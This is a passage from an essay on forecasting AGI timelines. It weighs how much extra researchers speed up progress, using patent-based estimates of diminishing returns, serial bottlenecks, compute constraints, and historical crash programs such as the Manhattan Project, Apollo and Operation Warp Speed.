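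Brooks was describing a single team building one product. Researchers in separate laboratories can read each other's papers without holding meetings, so the number of pairs of researchers greatly overstates the effort needed to coordinate a whole field. His law is more relevant if one very large project builds AGI.

### Estimates from patents and countries

Economists often estimate λ with a patent equation, which relates the logarithm of the number of patents to the logarithm of research spending. A coefficient of 0.2 means that 1% more spending goes with 0.2% more patents, and ten times the spending goes with about 1.6 times as many patents.

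*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects estimates of this kind. Its studies of American patents are by Pakes and Griliches (1984), Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1988) and Kortum (1992 and 1993). Porter and Stern (2000) compared the patent output of OECD countries. Gong, Greiner and Semmler (2004) fitted a modified version of Romer's growth model to the United States and Germany, and Abdih and Joutz (2006) estimated a long-run statistical relationship between research effort and knowledge.

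| Study | Method | Estimated λ | Output from ten times the research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kortum | patent equations | 0.12–0.30 | 1.3–2.0 times |
| Hall and colleagues | patent equations, some comparing each firm with itself over time | 0.16–0.34 | 1.4–2.2 times |
| Pakes and Griliches | patent equation with delayed effects of research | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Porter and Stern | patents across countries | 0.20–0.85 | 1.6–7.1 times |
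| Gong and colleagues | growth model fitted to two countries | 0.10–0.48 | 1.3–3.0 times |
| Abdih and Joutz | long-run relationship over time | 0.21 | 1.6 times |

All the estimates are below 1, and most are below 0.5. Besiroglu and colleagues chose 0.4 for their own illustrations. According to Erdil and colleagues, a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many earlier studies) by Sequeira and Neves also found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs. Sequeira and Neves's 2018 review found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas, so crowding seems to reduce researchers' output more than the exhaustion of easy ideas does.

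But an estimate for a firm may not hold for a field. A company that doubles its research budget may win patents that its rivals would otherwise have obtained, so its own gain is larger than the field's. If its discoveries also help rivals with their research, its own patents leave out part of the field's gain.

### Why λ is hard to measure

Steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), so a higher estimate of φ, the effect of existing knowledge, implies a lower estimate of λ, the effect of the number of researchers. Abdih and Joutz's λ of 0.21 comes with a φ of 1.44, and some of Porter and Stern's estimates also put φ above 1. The record of economic growth makes such values of φ implausible, and if they are too high, the estimates of λ may well be too low.

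Patents are a poor measure of ideas, which can make estimates of λ too low. A larger laboratory may file fewer patents per researcher but more valuable ones, in which case the equation underestimates λ. Some studies use patents to measure research effort rather than its results. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law then make effort appear to rise and fall with no effect on progress, which pushes the estimate of λ towards zero.

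Most patent equations use spending as a measure of effort. When a large field doubles its budget, part of the money goes into higher salaries and prices rather than more research. The return to spending is then lower than the return to people, even if each additional researcher is as productive as the existing ones.

Causation also runs both ways. A breakthrough attracts researchers, so a field may have more people because it was already doing well, which makes λ look too high. When a company adds staff to a failing project, λ looks too low. To separate the effects, economists need changes in headcount that are unrelated to the research's prospects, and [historical surges in effort] rarely meet that condition.

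The return to researchers also depends on their equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues use a model with separate exponents for people and capital. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, say, ten times as many researchers make progress 2.5 times as fast with the old equipment, but 4 times as fast if the equipment also grows tenfold. Besiroglu and colleagues also examined 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and found that performance rose clearly with the amount of computation used in training but was much more weakly associated with the researchers' estimated skill. A tenfold increase in AI researchers could therefore achieve little if they had to share the same computers.

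### The value of 0.4 for AI software

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, starts from a λ of about 0.4 for research on AI software. Erdil and colleagues estimated that value for the people working on the chess program Stockfish. *GATE* uses the chess estimate because chess had by far the best data, and describes its reliance on it as weak.

*GATE* tracks spending rather than headcount, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, its estimate of how strongly research labour responds to spending, to get 0.14. Under these assumptions, ten times the spending buys about 2.2 times the labour, and research goes about 1.4 times as fast. A forecaster who counts researcher-years should use 0.4, because 0.14 also includes the difficulty of turning money into researchers.

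The paper's range for the spending exponent, λ, is wide, from 0.0625 to 1. Its φ of 0.68 comes from setting λ to 0.4 and the overall return to software research, λ/(1 − φ), to 1.25. With λ = 1, the same return would give a φ of 0.2. Both values of φ are below 1, so the choice of λ doesn't affect whether percentage increases are the right trials, but it greatly affects how much harder research seems to get.

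Stockfish is a single program with a narrow goal, whereas AI researchers work on many problems in many organisations, so they may interfere with each other's work less often. But AI companies compete to build similar products and keep some of their results secret, which leads to duplication. A λ of 0.4 is therefore a reasonable working figure, in line with the estimates from patents, but nobody has measured it for AI research as a whole.

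### What λ does to a surge

With λ below 1, a forecaster has to raise each year's headcount to the power λ before adding it to the total, S, instead of adding up researcher-years directly. If φ is below 1, equal percentage increases in S, rather than in researcher-years, bring equal percentage improvements in technology.

Consider again the field that doubles its headcount every five years, and give it ten times its normal staff for one year:

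- At λ = 0.4, ten times the researchers work 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as fast.
- Headcount normally grows by 14.9% a year. L^0.4 therefore grows by 5.7% a year, and so does S.
- The crowded year adds 2.5 times as much as a normal year, raising S by 14.3%.
- Since log(1.143)/log(1.057) is about 2.4, the year counts as 2.4 normal years.

The table compares this with other values of λ. The last column shows how far the field is ahead of its old schedule ten years after headcount returns to normal.

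| λ | Speed of research during the surge | What the year counts as | Lead ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 6.6 normal years | 1.8 years |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 4.3 normal years | 1.4 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 2.4 normal years | 0.8 years |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 1.6 normal years | 0.4 years |
| 0 | 1 times | 1 normal year | none |

A low λ also brings the different counts closer together. If φ is 1, so that research does not get harder, the year counts as 10 normal years at λ = 1 but only 2.5 at λ = 0.4, which is almost the same as the 2.4 for φ below 1. For a short surge at λ = 0.4, the count therefore depends mostly on how much the extra people get in each other's way, and hardly at all on whether research gets harder as it proceeds.

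### When a forecaster can ignore λ

Davidson is right that a lower λ would not change his results if growth is steady. He assumes growth of 11% a year for AI and 4.3% for an ordinary field, so AI accumulates about two and a half times as many trials a year as an ordinary field. Lowering λ to 0.4 slows both by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio and his forecast for 2036 unchanged.

However, this holds only if λ is the same in AI as in the ordinary field. If λ were 0.4 in AI and 1 in the ordinary field, with the same φ in both, AI's faster growth would give it no advantage.

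Davidson's remark also fails when growth in the number of AI researchers changes, even without a surge. For his forecasts up to 2100, he assumes that this growth falls from 11% a year to 4% after 2036. At λ = 1, the 64 years from 2036 to 2100 contain as many trials as 33 years at the earlier pace. At λ = 0.4, they are equivalent to 41 years at that pace, because progress had depended less on the growing workforce and so slows more gradually.

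## Steps of research that more people cannot shorten

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) considers it implausible that a large enough workforce could finish any project in an afternoon. This would follow if λ stayed at 0.4 however many researchers were added, since ten times as many would make progress 2.5 times as fast, and a million times as many would make progress 250 times as fast. He argues that however many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

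Four things could limit how much adding people shortens AI research. One step may need the results of another. An experiment may take a fixed amount of time. Researchers may have to share scarce equipment, such as computers. And an idea may need time to develop, or to reach the people who can use it.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes ten years with its present staff. Eight of those years consist of work that more people could share, and the other two are serial. With a hundred times the staff, the eight years shrink to about a month but the two years remain, so the project takes 2.08 years. That is a speed-up of 4.8, and no workforce, however large, can achieve more than 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning in 1967 to programs running on many processors at once. If s is the serial share of the project and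 N is the multiple of the original staff,

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

| Staff, as a multiple of the original | Speed with 20% serial work | Gain from 1% more staff | Speed with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8% | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.29% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 0.04% | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 0.004% | 16 |

The third column shows the λ an economist would estimate from small changes in staff. At the original headcount the estimate would be 0.8, which would greatly overstate the benefit of a hundredfold expansion.

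Serial work also changes how trials spread over a field's history. If research does not get harder in the field whose headcount doubles every five years for sixty years, every 1% improvement requires the same amount of waiting and the same amount of divisible work. The last decade's share of the trials then depends on the amount of waiting.

| Serial share of the work at the original headcount | Share of trials in the last decade |
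|---|---|
| none (raw effort) | 75% |
| 0.1% | 57% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 20% | 21% |
| all (calendar years) | 17% |

Headcount grows about 4,000-fold over the sixty years, so a serial share that starts at 1% of the time needed for each improvement reaches 98% by the end. In a fast-growing field, even a little unavoidable waiting therefore makes raw effort an unreliable way to count attempts.

But the serial share can fall as tools improve. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of a factory's production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. He thinks such technology has usually improved fast enough that a lack of people and other inputs limited research more than the difficulty of dividing the work did. He has not measured this,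 and he says researchers have barely studied the question. If he is right, serial steps have rarely determined how fast research moves, and the main independent reason for counting calendar years no longer holds. Automation can also relieve bottlenecks. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

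### Steps that depend on earlier results

Serial time and researcher-years are separate requirements, and a field can have enough of one without having enough of the other. Suppose AGI needs 2,000 researcher-years of experiments, which any number of people can share, and a chain of theoretical advances, each building on the last, which takes a small group thirty years. If the two proceed in parallel, with 50 people on the experiments, the project takes forty years because the experiments take that long. With 100 people the experiments take twenty years, but the project still takes thirty because of the theory, as it would with 10,000 people. Adding people to the experiments brings AGI closer only up to about 67 people.

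A thousand people can easily divide up the testing of an existing system, but a new concept may have to wait until someone has worked with the old one long enough to see what is wrong with it. It is hard to know in advance how much of each kind of work AGI requires.

Davidson checked his constant-chance assumption with a sequential model, in which researchers complete at most one step per trial. He also tried a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision and human-level planning, that researchers can complete in any order. Each achievement has its own unknown chance of success, and the forecaster knows only that at least one is still missing.

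Davidson again keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%. If AGI needs two achievements, each must have a 50% chance of arriving within the century. The chance that both arrive in the first decade is about 0.8%, compared with 3% when AGI is a single achievement. Since the total for the century is the same, the chance must be higher in later decades. As of the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% for one achievement to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. Sequential steps have a similar but stronger effect.

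Extra requirements make AGI by 2036 more likely for two reasons. First, Davidson assumes the forecaster has already allowed for them when choosing the 25%. Someone who learns that AGI needs more steps than they had thought should lower that figure. Second, the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are missing. If both were known to be missing at the end of 2020, each would have about a 9% chance of arriving by 2036, and the chance of both arriving would be 0.8% instead of 5.4%.

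Davidson assumed in these calculations that each trial is a calendar year, so these models can't show that calendar years are the right trials. Ten sequential steps take at least ten years in his model only because each trial lasts a year. If a trial were a researcher-year, ten people could in principle complete all ten steps in one year, which a serial constraint should prevent. He also rejects very long chains of steps, because he thinks nobody in 1956 could reasonably have claimed that AGI needed so many steps that it could not arrive by 2020.

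### Experiments with a fixed duration

Even if a medical study has to last ten years, a hundred hospitals can each run one at the same time. A fixed duration delays results but doesn't necessarily limit how many arrive each year.

Suppose every experiment in the sixty-year field took two years and none depended on another. The number of results would still double every five years, but each doubling would come two years later. At any date the field would have about a quarter fewer results than without the delay, but the last decade would still account for about 75% of them. So fixed durations are a reason to count attempts in calendar years only when each experiment needs the result of the one before.

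AI research contains such chains. As Trammell explains, training an AI system involves some calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More computers let developers do more training runs at once, but shortening the serial part of a run requires technical advances such as faster chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats both the training of each new generation of systems and the limited computing power for parallel experiments as obstacles to very rapid progress. If each generation took six months to train, and developers needed its lessons before starting the next, they could train only twenty generations in a decade, however many researchers they had.

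Trammell shows that researchers could not avoid the chain by running every possible experiment at once, however many computers they had. Even if each adjustable number in an AI system could take only two values, a system with 10 trillion of them would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. With today's storage technology, a device that held all these settings would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to decide what to try next. This shows that some steps must follow others, but not that those steps are numerous enough or slow enough to have set the pace of the whole field.

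Faster chips also make it doubtful that each calendar year contains the same number of steps. A computer in 2020 could perform a given chain of calculations far faster than one in 1956. Experiments would have kept taking the same amount of time only if researchers had lengthened their calculations at the same rate as chips sped up.

### Shortages of computing power

How much extra researchers can achieve with a fixed number of computers depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Good researchers might learn as much from a few small, well-designed experiments as others learn from many large ones. Or every promising idea might eventually need a large test, in which case extra researchers would just wait for computer time.

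Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Their method relies on how firms respond to prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a firm that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more computing power per employee. A firm that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. In their simpler model, the relationship is

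ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is the computing power used for research, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to computing prices. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and if it is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power.

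Suppose computing power is fixed and researchers and computers start out equally important. A hundred times as many researchers would then multiply effective research effort by 35 at σ = 2.58, by 10 at σ = 1, by 2 at σ = 0.5, and not at all at σ = 0.

The simpler model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. Because larger AI systems need larger experiments, Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which the input to research is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest systems. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean near-perfect complements. The results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size experiment became more expensive.

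| Data or method | σ, computing power as the input | σ, near-full-size experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the alternative results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That description fits the fourth row poorly, because its result of 0.89 is below 1 and would make computing power and researchers mild complements even in the simpler model.

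A more basic problem is that Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each firm used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the estimate for full-size experiments badly wrong, since it fixes the number of those experiments in advance. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the resulting σ reflects how headcount moved with wages and computing prices and gives no independent information about research computing. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. The study is a useful first attempt, but it can't show which model is right.

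Even σ = 0 would not justify counting calendar years. Firms can buy more computing power, so progress would depend on how much they spent, and a forecaster should count computing power or experiments instead. However, if research always gets a third as much computing power as training, a firm can run the same number of full-size experiments each year however fast its budget grows. With σ = 0 and φ = 1, progress would then be the same every year. But that number stays constant only because the firm chooses to make its experiments bigger. It could run more by training smaller systems or by giving research a larger share of the budget. A sudden expansion may have to wait for new chips and data centres, but not for decades.

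### Ideas that mature slowly

People often solve a problem after putting it aside for a while. Psychologists call this incubation. If major discoveries depended on it, ten years of thought by one person might achieve more than one year by each of ten people.

In a typical experiment, one group works on a puzzle, does something else for a few minutes and then returns to it. Another group spends the same total time on the puzzle without a break. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined many such studies and found that breaks help. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) gives the average benefit across Sio and Ormerod's 117 studies as 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who took a break would do better than about 61% of those who did not. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and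 colleagues, 2024) found a somewhat larger average of 0.39 across 52 studies of creative tasks.

Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more after longer preparation, and more on tasks with many possible answers than on puzzles that require a single insight. A demanding activity during the break reduced the benefit. But in one experiment that Gilhooly describes, people who had got stuck on a geometry problem benefited as much from a 4-minute break as from a 12-minute one.

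This is very weak evidence about research that lasts decades. A researcher who works on a problem for a year already has hundreds of nights to forget about it, and can work on something else in the meantime. The famous stories of sudden insight are no better evidence. According to Gilhooly, the tales of Kekulé discovering the benzene ring in a dream and of compositions coming to Mozart complete and without error are false, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own insights nearly thirty years after they happened.

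How far extra researchers can replace incubation also depends on why incubation helps. One theory, for which Gilhooly finds some support, is that breaks help people forget a misleading approach. If so, a newcomer who never learned that approach might do just as well, and adding researchers could replace some of the waiting. If the mind instead keeps working on the problem unconsciously, as Gilhooly's own experiments suggest, the benefit would be harder to replace.

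### How long discoveries take to spread

A discovery may also take years to reach the people who can build on it. Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, found that academic research took roughly 20 years after it appeared to affect productivity in American manufacturing. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology and about 30 for academic science that reached an industry through other industries. *Research Lags Revisited* argues that agricultural research also takes a long time to affect production, and that many researchers underestimate the delay.

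These lags include the time firms and farms take to adopt a discovery, whereas a forecast of AGI only has to cover the time until someone builds it. The time results take to reach other researchers is more relevant and much shorter. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common lag at about three years, both between universities and between universities and firms. Individual discoveries can take far longer to spread, as Mendel's laws did, but a larger field has more people who might notice a neglected paper.

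A steady lag, like a fixed experiment length, delays trials but does not make every calendar year contain the same number of them. With a 20-year lag in a field that doubles every five years, only a sixteenth of the research done so far would have had time to take effect. A forecaster in 2020 would treat the research of 2000 to 2016 as the source of the trials between 2020 and 2036. If each researcher-year counted equally, there would still be many more trials per year in that later period than in earlier years.

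### When serial steps would justify counting years

Slow experiments and slow communication matter most when they are part of a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Such a chain justifies counting calendar years since 1956 only if it limited the pace of research for most of that time and the field was already large enough that more researchers could not have sped it up. Each step must also have taken about as long in 1960 as in 2020.

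The number of steps behind each percentage improvement must have stayed the same as well. If only the divisible work gets harder, a growing field can keep progress steady by hiring. If researchers also need more and more successive steps, hiring can't compensate and progress slows. Each doubling of elapsed time might then count the same, as it does in the research model when φ is below 1 and λ is 0. In that case, the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036 would count for only as much as the thirteen years before them.

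Whitfill and Wu's data cover staff and computing power, not the time researchers spend waiting for earlier results, and Trammell reads history as showing that staff and other inputs have usually limited progress more than waiting has. Serial steps therefore justify giving calendar years some weight, but only weakly support relying on them alone. Serial steps should matter most when a field expands suddenly, before its researchers have had time to develop better ways of dividing the work.

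## What crash programs show about buying time with money

A crash program suddenly expands research, so it is a rough test of what extra people can do in a short time. If only calendar time mattered, multiplying the spending would not bring the result any sooner. If every researcher-year counted equally, ten times the staff would finish in a tenth of the time at the same total cost. Economists who studied weapons and industrial research in the 1960s expected something in between, with each month saved costing more than the last.

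### Why speed costs more and more

Managers can speed up a project by hiring more people, who then get in each other's way, as Brooks's law describes. Managers can also start one step before the previous one is finished, and risk building on its errors. Or they can try several approaches at once, and pay for some that they would not have needed.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out the cost of the last method. One of his examples has 60 possible approaches, each with a 5% chance of success. An approach takes one period and costs $1,000. Together the 60 give a 95% chance that at least one works, and the project stops after the first period that brings a success. His formulas give these averages when the approaches are divided evenly between periods:

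| Approaches tried per period | Longest possible duration | Expected duration | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 periods | 19.1 periods | $19,100 |
| 10 | 6 periods | 2.4 periods | $23,800 |
| 20 | 3 periods | 1.5 periods | $29,700 |
| 30 | 2 periods | 1.2 periods | $36,400 |
| 60 | 1 period | 1 period | $60,000 |

Going from one approach at a time to ten saves almost 17 periods for $4,700. Going from ten to 60 saves another 1.4 periods and costs $36,200.

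In this model, each approach has the same chance of success however many others run beside it. Running more at once costs more only because the project pays for approaches that an early success would have made unnecessary. Speed can therefore be expensive even if every researcher-year counts equally. But if researchers learn from their failures, sixty attempts in succession are worth more than sixty at once, because later attempts can build on earlier results. Scherer also considered the opposite possibility, that teams working side by side give each other ideas, but thought the effect of learning over time was probably stronger.

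Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel approaches when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once lowers this to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the Air Force is more likely to have at least one good design. Further prototypes save more time but raise the expected cost, by about $0.6 million per month saved for the third, $2.2 million for the fourth and $4.8 million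 for the fifth.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out building prototypes one after another. Building up to three in succession would cost $80.4 million on average and take 65.7 months, so building even two at once costs extra money. Bernard Schriever, the general who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest way was also the cheapest. He had a point about very slow projects, which pay their permanent staff for longer.

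Economists measure the cost of speed as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project takes 1% less time. In Nelson's example it is about 0.4 for the third prototype, 1.1 for the fourth and 2.2 for the fifth. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the trade-off in 29 real product innovations and analysed what made the elasticity higher or lower. If crowding were the only source of extra cost, the elasticity would equal 1/λ − 1, where λ is the returns to parallel research. At λ = 0.4 the elasticity would be 1.5, and halving a project's duration would take 5.7 times the staff for half as long, or 2.8 times the total cost. But real elasticities also include the cost of errors and unneeded approaches, so calculating λ directly from them would give too low a value.

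Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call the same effect "time compression diseconomies", meaning that spending at a given rate for two years adds more to a firm's know-how than spending at twice that rate for one. At λ = 0.4, the faster program would produce about two-thirds as much as the slower one. They say that crash research programs are typically less effective than slower ones, but they rely on two studies from the 1960s and were writing about competition between firms. Faster research may also be of lower quality. Caicedo and Pearce (2024), in *Need for Speed*, found that innovation at large American firms had become faster while its quality declined, and used a policy change to show a trade-off between speed and quality.

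### Seven programs

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares those two successes with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. The table also includes a third success, Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines, and ends with two programs aimed at artificial intelligence. Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

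| Program and goal | Known at the start | Spending or staff | Planned duration | Outcome | Likely duration otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project: an atomic bomb | nuclear fission, but nobody had produced a chain reaction | 0.4% of GDP at its peak; nearly 1 in 1,000 Americans | about 3 years | first test after 3.5 years | unknown; the Soviet Union succeeded in 1949, with the help of spies |
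| Apollo: people on the Moon and safely back | rockets that could put a person in orbit | 0.4% of GDP at its peak | under 9 years | landing after 8 years | unknown; no other country had done it fifty years later |
| Warp Speed: 300 million vaccine doses | vaccine technologies developed for other diseases | $13 billion committed by the end of 2020 | first doses within 8 months | first doses after 7 months, but far fewer than 300 million by early 2021 | 10 years or more at the usual pace |
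| US war on cancer (1971): cures | effective treatments for some cancers, but little about how most begin | about $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | none in law; some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976 | many better treatments, no general cure | unknown |
| US fusion program: a demonstration power plant | fusion in hydrogen bombs, but no way to get net energy from a reactor | just under $0.5 billion a year in the mid-1980s | 20 years, under a 1980 law | no plant by the deadline | unknown |
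| Fifth Generation: computers that reason and converse | programming languages based on logic | about $400 million in total | 10 years | parallel computers, but not the reasoning or conversation | fluent conversation came after 40 years, by another method |
| Strategic Computing: self-driving vehicles and advice for pilots and commanders | programs that applied experts' rules | about $1 billion in total | 10 years | useful components, but not machine intelligence | driverless vehicles finished a desert race after 22 years |

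The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium took about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money, and the Los Alamos laboratory only 4%, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Nearly two-thirds of Apollo's $19.4 billion went on Saturn V rockets and the spacecraft they carried. *Managing America to the Moon* accordingly treats Apollo as an achievement in program management, and calls "big science" mostly a misnomer for building huge machines.

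The bomb program also spent money to save time by pursuing several approaches at once. In 1942, the authorities backed five ways of producing bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of which methods seemed most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, the centrifuge looked like one of the two best, but it proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled its plant eleven months later. A project that had relied on the centrifuge alone would have lost most of a year.

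This speed was expensive. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was $148 million. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who took the plan to Roosevelt, later guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. The overruns did not stop the project because Congress knew almost nothing about it.

### What Warp Speed shortened

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the auditors who work for the US Congress, shows which steps of vaccine development money and urgency could shorten. The savings came from overlapping steps and cutting the gaps between them:

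- At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company already had more than ten such studies.
- One company took three weeks to review its mid-stage results and begin moving to the final trial, instead of the usual six months.
- Every company that had reached its final trial by January 2021 had started it before its first trial was complete.
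- Companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. In some cases, the government took on the financial risk that the vaccine would fail.

Other steps kept their order or their length. All six companies still tested their vaccines for safety in a small number of people before giving them to thousands. The first two vaccines needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and the companies then followed volunteers for about two months to look for side effects. These two waits took nearly three of the seven months between the program's launch and the first public vaccinations, and more money could not have shortened them. A full licence normally requires six months of follow-up, so the regulator also saved time by accepting less evidence for emergency use.

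Manufacturing was the hardest part to speed up. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually arrived within a week, and trained staff were hard to find. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses.

Warp Speed accounts for only part of the time saved in developing vaccines in 2020. GAO says developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or longer, but much of the work on the underlying technologies was already complete, and the first human trials began in March 2020, two months before the program did. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, took no American development money, although it did have a large advance order. Comparing 2020 with the usual ten years therefore shows how much faster development went, but not how much of the gain came from the program's $13 billion.

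### Known designs and unknown principles

The three programs that succeeded all started with a fairly good idea of what to build. The other four needed something nobody knew how to do, such as stopping cancers in general or making a machine reason about everyday life. The usual lesson is that money can speed up engineering a known design much more than searching for an unknown principle.

Teece (2008) provides a small independent test, using twenty projects in which firms built factories abroad with American technology. He found that speeding up cost more when nobody had used the technology commercially before. This is better evidence than a list of successes and failures because it compares the cost of speed in similar projects. But none of the firms was looking for a new scientific principle, so the test covers only a small part of the range of projects.

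Whether money can buy time may depend on whether researchers can list the candidate approaches in advance, even if they don't know which will succeed. In Scherer's model, each of the 60 approaches is unlikely to work, but money buys a great deal of time because the researchers can list them all at the start. Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and could have hired more people to test them faster. The bomb builders also had a list, of five methods. In 1971, however, nobody could have listed treatments that probably included a general cure for cancer.

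The AI programs show how a large project can fail to include the approach that would work. The Fifth Generation project concentrated on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The systems that eventually conversed fluently were neural networks, which learn from examples. Scherer had warned in 1966 that when one organisation pursues several approaches, they tend to stay close to the ideas its leaders favour. Even with ten times the budget, the project might only have done more logic programming.

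However, the unsuccessful programs also got less money. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached 0.4% of American GDP. The money authorised for cancer came to about 0.04% a year, fusion peaked at roughly 0.01%, and each AI program cost 0.001% to 0.002% of its country's GDP a year. The AI programs are therefore weak evidence about what an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have achieved. Warp Speed is the main evidence that having a known design matters apart from spending, since it succeeded with $13 billion, only about 0.06% of GDP.

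A known design does not guarantee success either. After the oil crises, the United States created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large-scale production of oil substitutes. Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War, so the chemistry was already known. The program closed in 1986, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to lower energy prices, environmental problems, poor administration and a lack of political support. American energy research as a whole got about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, as much as Apollo's annual average, but it had several conflicting goals and its products had to sell. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* also emphasise this difference.

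Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the war on cancer a failure, since many cancers are now treatable and researchers learned a great deal. The productivity of cancer research also rose until the mid-1980s in the figures from Bloom and colleagues, so the extra researchers of the 1970s evidently did more than hinder each other.

### Famous successes and missing comparisons

Crash programs become famous mostly by succeeding. People who want more money for solar power or cybersecurity call for a new Manhattan Project, not a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation. No complete list of crash programs exists, so we can't infer how often they work from three successes out of seven. Governments also tend to start such programs when experts already think the goal is within reach. American work on the bomb made little progress for more than two years after Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, and expanded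 only after encouraging calculations arrived from Britain. A crash program may therefore start just when rapid progress was about to become possible anyway.

Hindsight creates a similar problem for the distinction between designs and principles. The atomic bomb looks like a known design because it worked. When Roosevelt gave his first approval in January 1942, nobody had produced a chain reaction, and in 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos discovered that their original plan for a plutonium bomb could not work. The Fifth Generation's planners also believed in 1982 that they knew roughly what to build. A fair test would classify each program by what experts believed at the start, and the distinction would then separate successes from failures less clearly.

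The most serious weakness is that nobody knows how long any of these projects would have taken at a normal pace. Scherer thought the trade-off was "exceptionally difficult" to measure because researchers can seldom repeat a project under controlled conditions. Suppose a crash program employs ten times the usual staff and finishes in four years. Then λ is 0.3 if the project would otherwise have taken eight years, 0.6 if sixteen, and 1 if forty. Historians could defend any of the three for the atomic bomb, so its record doesn't show how strongly the number of researchers affects the pace.

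But the Manhattan Project is evidence against the most extreme version of the calendar-year count, in which headcount makes no difference. The small committee that studied uranium from 1939 could not have built the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford even by 1955. When most of the work is construction and testing, a hundred thousand workers make far more progress in a year than a few dozen do.

### Which kind of project AGI is

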